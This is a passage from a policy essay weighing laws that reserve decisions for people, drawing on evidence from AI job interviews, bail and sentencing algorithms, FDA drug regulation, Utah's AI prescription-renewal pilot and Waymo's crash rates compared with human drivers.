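A newer experiment, reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The jobs were in entry-level customer service in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

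Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from AI interviews. Because the last two figures count all applicants, they imply that AI interviews led to more hires, who were about as likely to last a month as the others. Applicants were randomly assigned to an AI or human interviewer, so the researchers could compare the two without knowing how rejected applicants would have done.

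The experiment shows that the wording of a mandate matters. A law requiring a person to conduct the interview would have blocked the improvement from AI interviews, but a law requiring only that a person make the hiring decision would have allowed it. The experiment did not test removing the recruiter who makes that decision.

*Better Together* (2025) describes a way to isolate what information from an AI interview adds to a recruiter's judgment. Every candidate takes the AI interview, but only some recruiters see the report on it, and the managers who interview the finalists don't know which recruiters saw it. This design still can't show how the rejected candidates would have done.

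### Child welfare and college admissions

Some of the best evidence for human discretion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls about possible child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. An algorithm gives them a risk score. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. The workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%, according to a study by Cheng and colleagues that Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

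A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions were better, since the county may never learn whether a child was in danger in a case it didn't investigate. A study by De-Arteaga and colleagues avoids part of this problem by looking at cases in which the score on the screen was wrong, which the researchers could tell without knowing what later happened to the child. Workers were less likely to follow the score in these cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

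Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The 19,545 applications were randomly assigned to show admissions officers one model's score or the other's. A more favorable score made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

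This design has no missing outcomes, because it measures only the officers' decisions, and every applicant gets one. But it can't show whether the decisions were good. The officers may have corrected for arbitrary scores by reading each file closely, or they may have ignored the scores, in which case the university gained little from the software.

Accuracy can also be an unhelpful measure in admissions, because these models predicted whom the university would admit based on whom it had admitted before. If officers began to favor a kind of student their predecessors had overlooked, every such decision would count as an error.

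### Do bad overrides justify removing the person?

Bail is the strongest case for removing the person, because the law in the mid-Atlantic city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. That makes it hard to defend their decisions as serving some other goal. Even when Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Only about a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

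Sentencing is different, because judges may also consider blame, deterrence and mercy. Virginia's judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Youth raises the predicted risk of a new crime, but many people think it also makes a defendant less blameworthy. In a study that counts only new crimes, such mercy will look like a mistake. Yet the same judges departed from the tool in the other direction for Black defendants, giving them longer sentences. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommended default and set harsher bond conditions for Black defendants than for white defendants in comparable cases. Judges in both states had discretion to show mercy, but they also seem to have used it in biased ways.

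A person may also know something that the file leaves out. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) modeled the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and looked for rulings that no simple rule could explain. These made up 2% to 33% of a magistrate's cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers checked a sample of these rulings by hand, and every one involved a data error, charges outside the county, or some detail from the hearing that the database lacked. They conclude that people are always needed for recourse, meaning a way to correct a wrong decision.

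But two magistrates facing similar cases ruled the same way only about 55% of the time. A court could keep the useful part of their role by having a person correct the file and then running the algorithm again.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested whether answering to voters improves elected judges' decisions. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal. Defendant misconduct hardly changed. Answering to voters can reward caution over accuracy, because voters may notice a released defendant who commits a crime but rarely hear about a harmless one who sat in jail.

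An algorithm can offset some of that pressure. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges still make the decision, but take less of the blame for releasing someone when they can point to a recommendation.

Human review may be worth more than error rates show, because it makes someone answerable to the person affected. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an employer when a manager reviewed an AI system's rejection. Their approval is a benefit, though it doesn't show that the reviews were accurate.

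Critics of mandates can reply that all these aims should be stated and measured. If Virginia wants mercy for young defendants, it can write a discount for youth into its sentencing rule. Every 19-year-old would then get it, whichever judge heard the case, and the state could see how much extra crime it was accepting in return. If a reviewer is meant to provide recourse, an agency can track how many errors people report, how many it corrects and how long that takes. In the mid-Atlantic city, anyone who says that discretion serves some other purpose should be able to name a benefit that justifies about 300 incidents a year.

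This reply is right about any aim that people can describe in advance. It is weaker for unusual cases that the rules don't cover, and for decisions like admissions, where people disagree about what a good result would be. Even in those cases, an agency can require written reasons for each override. It could also allow overrides only when they are based on the kinds of facts that the better bail judges used, such as addiction or an inability to pay.

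## Deaths and illness attributed to delay in medical and scientific AI

A rule that keeps a medical program out of use leaves no record of each decision, as court records do when a judge overrides an algorithm, so the number of patients the rule harmed has to be estimated. Economists have made such estimates about drugs since the 1970s, and critics of human-role mandates now apply the same reasoning to AI.

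### The argument from drug regulation

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a European remedy for morning sickness that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required manufacturers to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

Pandolfi argues in *The Invisible Graveyard* that that law made the FDA fear approving a harmful drug but not delaying a good one. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, though hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. The economist Alex Tabarrok says people who die waiting for a drug are buried in an "invisible graveyard."

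Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) gave an early and influential estimate of the loss. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after 1962. Peltzman projected how many would have appeared without that year's drug law and concluded that patients lost far more by going without useful drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

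But Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell in Britain during the 1960s, by about threefold, compared with about sixfold in the United States. The American law therefore probably explains only part of the U.S. decline.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found in the early 1970s that British doctors could prescribe many useful drugs years before American doctors could, and he called the gap the "drug lag." Pandolfi cites an estimate that a three-year wait for beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, may have caused about 30,000 American deaths. A full count would also subtract the harm that waiting prevented. Practolol, one of the beta blockers that Britain adopted early, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

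Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later, which suggests that hiring more reviewers is a better way to save time than hurrying them.

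### How much error to accept

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat asked how strict the FDA should be in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). The agency usually accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck. With a trial of a given size, lowering that chance means rejecting more good drugs. A simplified version of their calculation is

$$\text{expected harm} = (1-p)\,\alpha H + p\,\beta B$$

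Here p is the probability that the drug works, α is the chance of approving it if it doesn't, and β is the chance of rejecting it if it does. H is the harm a drug that doesn't work would do, and B is what patients lose if they never get one that works.

"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" calculates the best α, the accepted chance that a trial passes an ineffective drug, for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best α was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%. By this calculation, the FDA is much too cautious about some diseases and slightly too lenient about others, so deaths from delayed approval are a reason to adjust the standard case by case rather than lower it everywhere.

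### What American law requires of medical AI

In the United States, the FDA regulates products and the states decide who may practice medicine. No single rule requires a doctor to approve whatever a medical AI system does.

Software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, and many devices need the FDA's clearance before sale. A 2016 law exempts some programs, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on January 29, explains the four conditions:

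- The program doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The FDA's 2022 guidance exempted only programs that offered a list of options. Critics said this made developers invent choices where medical guidelines pointed to one best treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce its device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Such a program may, for example, name one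 antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

The exemption still doesn't cover programs used for urgent decisions, because a doctor would have little time to check the program's reasoning. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. Programs that advise patients directly can't qualify either.

The guidance doesn't ban AI from working alone. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. But a developer who keeps a professional involved may avoid the clearance process. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* argues that this steers companies toward less useful products, and gives the example of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI designed to fit a separate exemption for general wellness software.

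State law is the stricter barrier because it reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Some states have added explicit bans on AI therapy. Illinois passed one of the first in August 2025, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Under the Illinois act, AI may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions on its own, and a licensed professional must review any treatment plan it drafts. Therapists may still use it for paperwork. Utah has a lighter rule that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they do with personal information.

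The Illinois ban could keep people from treatment that would help them. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored the chatbot's messages and stepped in when necessary, so the trial didn't test unsupervised therapy. The ban also leaves people free to confide in a general-purpose chatbot, which may be worse than one designed for therapy.

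### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone furthest in waiving the rule that a professional must prescribe. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

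The program checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about their health, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. In phase one a doctor must approve each recommended renewal. In phase two the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacist, and the company checks 10% of cases. In a third phase, checks would rely on random samples.

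According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of drugs can move to phase two only after 250 renewals within that group and with the office's approval. A licensed physician's name stays on every prescription throughout. Utah would therefore still require a person to be responsible for each decision after it stops requiring a person to make it.

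No published result yet shows how the AI performs without a doctor, because doctors were still reviewing every renewal in August. The figures for the first five months, in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What the AI did | Requests | What the doctor thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | Agreed with 655, wanted more information on 65 |
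| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | Agreed with 193, found 87 overcautious |

According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewers might have missed it too. The state has since begun an independent review.

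About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit. The pilot has no comparison group, and with only 250 renewals, the true rate of serious harm could exceed 1% even if none of them hurt anyone.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April it asked officials to suspend the pilot. It argued that renewals let doctors adjust the dose and check for side effects or new drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that doctors were reviewing every recommendation. That answers the board's objection to phase one, but not to the phases in which most renewals would go out unreviewed.

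In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One company in the state's program, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams.

Utah says it is less willing to test a tool when a wrong answer could cause more severe or less reversible harm. This is a sensible start, but by Isakov and colleagues' reasoning, the state should also consider the harm to patients who get no answer. A very safe acne program can save few lives, while a moderately risky tool could be worth testing on a deadly disease in a county with no specialist.

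### An estimate of what delay costs

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting it. Multiplying the two gives 37,500 deaths a year, but a ban on automated renewals can't explain all of them, because the 30% includes people who can't afford the drug. The total also leaves out any harm the AI might do.

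A fairer estimate needs six inputs. The ones below are invented, for a program that renews heart medicines:

- Patients (N): 10 million people take the drugs.
- Uptake (u): 20% of them would use the program.
- Delay (m): the law keeps it off the market for 24 months.
- Benefit (b): if the program works, it prevents 1 death per 10,000 users a year. This would be true if 2% of users would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and going without raised their risk of dying that year by half a percentage point.
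- Harm (h): if it doesn't work, it causes 2 extra deaths per 10,000 users a year, for example by renewing drugs that have become dangerous for the patient.
- Probability that it works (p): 80%.

The expected number of deaths from the delay is

$$L = N u \,\frac{m}{12}\,\bigl[\,p b - (1-p)h\,\bigr]$$

With these inputs L is 160, so the delay results in 160 more deaths. Whether L is positive or negative depends on how likely the program is to work and how the harm compares with the benefit. The number of patients, the uptake and the length of the delay affect only its size. The table keeps the benefit at 1 death prevented per 10,000 users. A negative number means that the delay saves lives.

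| Probability that it works | Harm of 1 per 10,000 | Harm of 2 per 10,000 | Harm of 6 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 320 | 280 | 120 |
| 80% | 240 | 160 | −160 |
| 60% | 80 | −80 | −720 |

Someone who is 80% sure of the program and someone who is 60% sure will disagree about whether the same law kills people or protects them. Utah's results so far don't show which is right. The same formula works for illness, with hospital admissions in place of deaths, and the law could turn out to increase one while reducing the other.

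The effect of a delay also depends on how people use it. Suppose a six-month trial could show for certain whether the program works. Releasing the program at once saves an expected 160 lives over the two years. Testing it first and releasing it only if it works saves an expected 240, because the trial removes the risk of two years of harm. In this example, any conclusive trial shorter than a year saves more lives on average than immediate release, but a delay without testing saves fewer. Regulators could also release the program and withdraw it if it failed, which would make waiting less attractive.

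The estimate also assumes that patients get nothing in the meantime. In Utah they can already renew prescriptions through the AI, with a doctor approving the result. If this reviewed version reached three quarters of the same patients and worked equally well, requiring a doctor's approval would result in 40 deaths instead of 160. The number would be lower still if the doctors caught some of the dangerous renewals, though reviewers can also make a good program's answers worse.

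### When the law isn't the obstacle

Critics point out that many medical AI products reach other countries first. In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, the Harvard physicians Dreyer and Hillis cite a review which found that 97% of ophthalmology AI devices were available in the European Union but only 8% in the United States. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray program can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorized for five in America. Dreyer and Hillis disclose ties to the company through board service and research. These gaps come mainly from the FDA's clearance process, so repealing a rule that requires a doctor to make the decision wouldn't close them.

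FDA clearance doesn't guarantee that a device will be used. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only two kinds of AI device with more than 10,000 claims each. One kind, for diabetic eye disease, had about 15,000, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. The claims exclude unbilled use, and adoption has probably grown since. Still, the FDA had allowed AI to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist since 2018, and few patients got it. If uptake in the heart-drug example were 1% instead of 20%, the delay would cause 8 deaths.

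Hospitals may be slow to adopt AI because insurers pay too little or because the software fits badly into their work. Law can also slow adoption, since doctors remain liable for errors made with AI. But repealing human-role mandates alone might have little effect on adoption.

Some tools also spread widely without helping patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at one academic hospital system, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. In the early 2000s many hospitals bought software to help radiologists read mammograms, and later studies found more false alarms but no improvement in cancer detection, according to Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?*. The FDA often clears such software without proof that it improves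 patients' health, so clearance alone is a poor reason to set p at 80%.

Clinicians were in the loop in both cases, so these failures don't show that mandates protect patients. Newer tools can also do much better. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 29% more breast cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, with 44% fewer scan readings.

An early disaster can also delay the good tools that come after it. Gene therapy research slowed for years after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a 1999 trial. The thalidomide scandal led to the law that Peltzman blamed for keeping drugs from patients. In the heart-drug example, a program that works saves 200 lives a year. If a failed program made regulators block a good successor for five years, 1,000 people would die who could have been saved. A 20% chance of that equals 200 expected deaths,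 more than the 160 lives gained by releasing the program early. Critics who count deaths from delayed approval should count these deaths as well, though a mandate prevents them only if it stops the failure.

### Do any rules slow scientific AI?

Few laws reserve scientific work for people. American patent law recognizes only people as inventors, and a clinical trial needs a qualified human investigator. But a laboratory can use AI to propose a hypothesis or analyze data without anyone's permission.

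As AI makes hypotheses easier to produce, the capacity to test them becomes more likely to limit research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that choosing which ideas to pursue becomes a problem even before laboratory testing, because every simulation and model call still costs money. This is an argument about where research will slow down rather than a measurement, but the limits it describes would remain even if legislators repealed every human-role mandate.

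People often keep a role in science even where no law requires it. Google's Co-Scientist has AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but experts chose which ones to test in the laboratory, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. Someone has to choose when there are more ideas than laboratories can test. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) is more optimistic and predicts that AI will design better experiments by reconciling earlier results, even where physical experiments still limit the speed of research.

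Suppose a biology project takes three months to plan and nine to test. If AI cut the planning time to zero, the project would still take nine months. A law requiring a scientist to spend a week approving the design would add about 3% to that, or nothing if the scientist could do it while waiting for a free laboratory.

The same law would slow research done entirely in software far more. Sakana AI's AI Scientist goes from an initial idea to a draft paper without a laboratory. If a person had to spend a week approving each experiment, the program would spend most of its time waiting.

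## Requiring a person behind the wheel: an estimate for self-driving vehicles

The estimate for heart medicines used invented inputs because nobody has measured the real ones, but most of the inputs for self-driving cars are available. Police record crashes, states estimate how far people drive, and American companies must report their driverless vehicles' crashes to the federal government. Lawmakers can therefore work out roughly how many injuries a rule requiring a person behind the wheel would cause or prevent.

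### The proposals

California's legislature has passed two bills requiring a human operator in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds, from delivery vans to the largest trucks. The Teamsters union sponsored the first bill and highway safety advocates backed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing regulation was sufficient. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, told Fortune (2023) that driverless trucks were dangerous and that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs.

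The 2024 bill would have kept the requirement until at least 2030, according to Land Line's *California governor again rejects limitation on autonomous trucks* (2024). In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California was already the only state actively prohibiting heavy driverless vehicles, and that its Department of Motor Vehicles was drafting rules to allow them in phases.

Similar proposals then appeared for robotaxis. In 2025 legislators in Washington State and Massachusetts and city councilors in Boston proposed requiring an operator in every autonomous vehicle (Understanding AI, *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*). One Boston councilor said his main concern was "the loss of jobs and livelihoods." The city's draft ordinance also gave the Teamsters and three other labor groups seats on a committee that would advise on whether to allow the vehicles (Reason, 2025).

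The Minneapolis City Council went further in 2026, passing an ordinance that required a human monitor in each robotaxi. As proposed, the monitor would be a licensed driver with immediate access to the controls, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). Supporters said the rule would keep people safe and save thousands of rideshare jobs. Mayor Jacob Frey called it a back-door ban and vetoed it. In October, an attempt to override the veto received seven of the nine votes it needed (MPR News (2026), *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*).

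The supporters' two aims conflict. If robotaxi companies hired monitors and kept operating, Uber and Lyft drivers would still lose passengers to robotaxis, though some drivers could become monitors. The ordinance would best protect the drivers' current jobs by keeping robotaxis out, but then people would drive those miles at the usual human crash rate.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

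The best evidence on how often that happens comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Waymo counts a crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault.

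Waymo's own researchers built the human benchmark and published the method in peer-reviewed papers. They did it in four steps:

- They took police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
- They counted vehicles in injury crashes, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice. This matches how they count Waymo's cars.
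- They raised the human rate because people never report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.
- They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

Without the third step, which corrects for unreported crashes, Waymo's advantage would be smaller but still 74%, based on a human rate of about 2.56. Crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, with no such correction.

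The choice of human drivers for the comparison is more debatable, because the benchmark includes drunk and exhausted people, whereas a robotaxi may replace a sober professional. Waymo says no public data would allow a comparison with taxi or rideshare drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and non-crashes, then judged which remaining incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin,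 where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Insurance claims also suggest that self-driving vehicles are safer. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, covered 25 million self-driven miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was 90% compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

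All three comparisons use Waymo's mileage figures. Other robotaxi companies don't publish theirs, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. A good record at Waymo doesn't show that its competitors are as safe.

### Injury crashes caused by a mandate

Let M be the robotaxi miles that a mandate prevents, in millions. Let h and w be the injury crash rates of human drivers and Waymo, and let s be the share of those miles that people would drive instead. The number of extra injury crashes is

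$$M\,(s h - w)$$

The share s is below 1 if some passengers would otherwise take a bus or stay at home. It also falls if robotaxis drive empty between passengers more than the cars they replace do.

Suppose a city's mandate prevents 10 million miles of driverless travel a year. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so about 200 of them would cover that distance in a year. The table gives the extra injury crashes per year.

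| Crash rates taken from | People drive all the miles instead | People drive half the miles instead |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 14 | 4 |
| All Waymo's cities | 31 | 12 |
| San Francisco | 60 | 27 |

The mandate increases injuries in every case, and the largest estimate is fifteen times the smallest. At the average injury rates, it would reduce injuries only if people drove less than 18% of the miles that self-driving vehicles would have driven without it.

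A national mandate that stopped all of Waymo's current driving would have a larger effect. Waymo estimates in its June safety update that its cars have about 13 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would, or nearly 700 a year.

These figures have a serious gap for Minneapolis and Boston because, as Waymo acknowledges, its data come from cities without appreciable snow. Waymo has been testing its cars in Minneapolis winters with people behind the wheel, but nobody has published a driverless crash rate for snow. The figures also don't cover heavy trucks, so they can't show whether Newsom was right to veto the California bills.

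### Why deaths are harder to estimate

The commonly cited American traffic death rate, 1.26 per 100 million miles, is from 2023. The rate fell to 1.10 in 2025 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, 2026) and 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 3.4 at the 2023 rate, 3.0 at the 2025 rate and 2.8 at the 2026 rate.

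With so few expected deaths, the comparison depends mostly on chance. Even if self-driving cars had one-fifth of the 2025 death rate, there would be a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. If exactly one person had died, the true death rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice the human rate. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for city driving because it includes freeways and country roads.

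Waymo therefore combines deaths with serious injuries rather than publishing a separate comparison for deaths. It reports 95% fewer of these crashes, a reduction of 55. That is encouraging, but a car could in principle be good at avoiding serious injuries and still have a rare fault that kills people.

The number of lives at stake depends mostly on how much driverless driving a mandate prevents. At the 2025 rate, people driving 10 million miles a year would cause about one death every nine years, so a single city's mandate might lead to one additional death a decade at most. If a national mandate kept driverless cars from driving a tenth of all American miles, people driving those miles would cause about 3,700 deaths a year. Driverless cars half as deadly as human drivers would prevent about 1,800 of those deaths. The victims would belong to what critics of drug regulation call the invisible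 graveyard, since nobody could say which crashes a driverless car would have avoided.

### Does human error cause 94% of crashes?

Advocates of self-driving cars have often argued that the cars could prevent most traffic deaths because human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from a 2015 report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration on 5,470 crashes that its investigators examined between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they identified a "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events, and in 94% of cases they assigned it to a driver. The report warned against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash. If a driver misses a stop sign behind an overgrown tree and crashes, the last failure is the driver's, but trimming the tree might also have prevented the crash.

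Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, replacing them wouldn't prevent that many, because software makes its own mistakes and other people can still run into a driverless car.

In 2020 IIHS researchers reached a much lower estimate from the same survey. They calculated that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if their only advantages were seeing better than people and never getting drunk or sleepy. Most of the rest involved bad predictions or choices, such as driving too fast, and a self-driving car could make the same mistakes if its designers allowed them. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, which may help explain why they reduce crashes by much more than a third. Now that measured crash rates exist, neither estimate is a good basis for a law.

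### RAND's case against waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, modeled how many lives could be lost by waiting for near-perfect self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They tested hundreds of scenarios, varying how quickly the cars were adopted and improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some the difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

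A simplified example shows why. Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year on the miles that self-driving cars would take over. If regulators allow the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and the cars improve by ten percentage points a year, they save 100 lives in the first year, 200 in the second and 3,600 over eight years. If regulators wait until the cars are 90% safer, in year nine, those 3,600 people die. Both policies save 900 lives a year from then on, so waiting never makes up for the earlier deaths.

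Waiting can be the better choice only if early release causes harm later. A scandal that kept the cars off the road for four years, starting in year nine, would cancel the whole gain from early release. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had a similar setback. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended its permits, and General Motors later closed the service. But Waymo kept expanding, so the backlash didn't stop the technology as a whole.

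Later data support RAND's assumption that self-driving cars could become much safer than human drivers, at least for injuries on city streets. But the rapid adoption behind the model's largest numbers still lacks support, since Waymo has 4,000 cars and there are 298 million registered vehicles. Part of the dilemma is now obsolete, because a regulator who required 75% fewer injury crashes could already allow Waymo's cars on the streets where they have been tested. Nobody can yet say whether they reduce deaths by that much.

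### Freeways and the idle driver

Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. In November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. This was its second freeway pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway rides in California.

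Crash rates leave out near misses like these, in which a car drives through a work zone and hits nobody but might have killed a road worker on another day. Three cars entered the same closure, which also shows how one fault can affect a whole fleet.

An attentive person at the wheel might well have kept the cars out of the closure, because there was probably time to see it and steer away. But staying attentive is hard. IIHS notes that people who supervise partly automated cars get bored, and many trust the technology too much. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's safety driver had been looking at a phone.

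Nobody has measured whether an operator makes a Waymo safer. Of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened under human supervision, but without the number of supervised miles, crash rates with and without supervision can't be compared.

We can still estimate the most an operator could add to safety on city streets. Suppose operators could prevent every injury crash except front-to-rear collisions. Those made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and Understanding AI reports that a human driver hitting a Waymo from behind is one of the most common kinds. Waymo's injury crash rate would then fall from 0.67 to about 0.32 per million miles. But if the requirement made Waymo give up more than a tenth of its miles, and people drove them instead, the extra crashes would outnumber the ones the operators prevented.

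Operators would also be expensive for what they prevented. Driving 10 million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour takes 500,000 hours, which costs $8 million at $16 an hour. Even these perfect operators would prevent only three or four injury crashes, at about $2.3 million per crash. Most of those crashes would be minor, since only about three of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes so far caused a serious injury or death.

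The case for an operator is stronger where a company has little experience, such as on freeways or in snow. California requires companies to test with a safety driver before they carry passengers without one. Minneapolis could similarly have required monitors until a company had driven a set distance through the city's winters and published its crash rate.

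## How much output is lost when tasks are reserved for people

No economy-wide data are as good as crash records, and there is no accepted figure for the output lost to human-role mandates. Economists have a standard way to estimate the loss, and it shows which assumptions most affect the result.

### Cost shares times savings

Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, gives the effect on total output when one task gets cheaper. Output rises by roughly the task's share of all costs multiplied by the proportional saving. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of costs and software makes it 20% cheaper, output rises by about 0.2%. A law that keeps the software out of bookkeeping loses that 0.2%:

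$$\text{loss} \approx r\,c$$

Here r is the cost share of the reserved tasks, and c is the saving that the mandate prevents.

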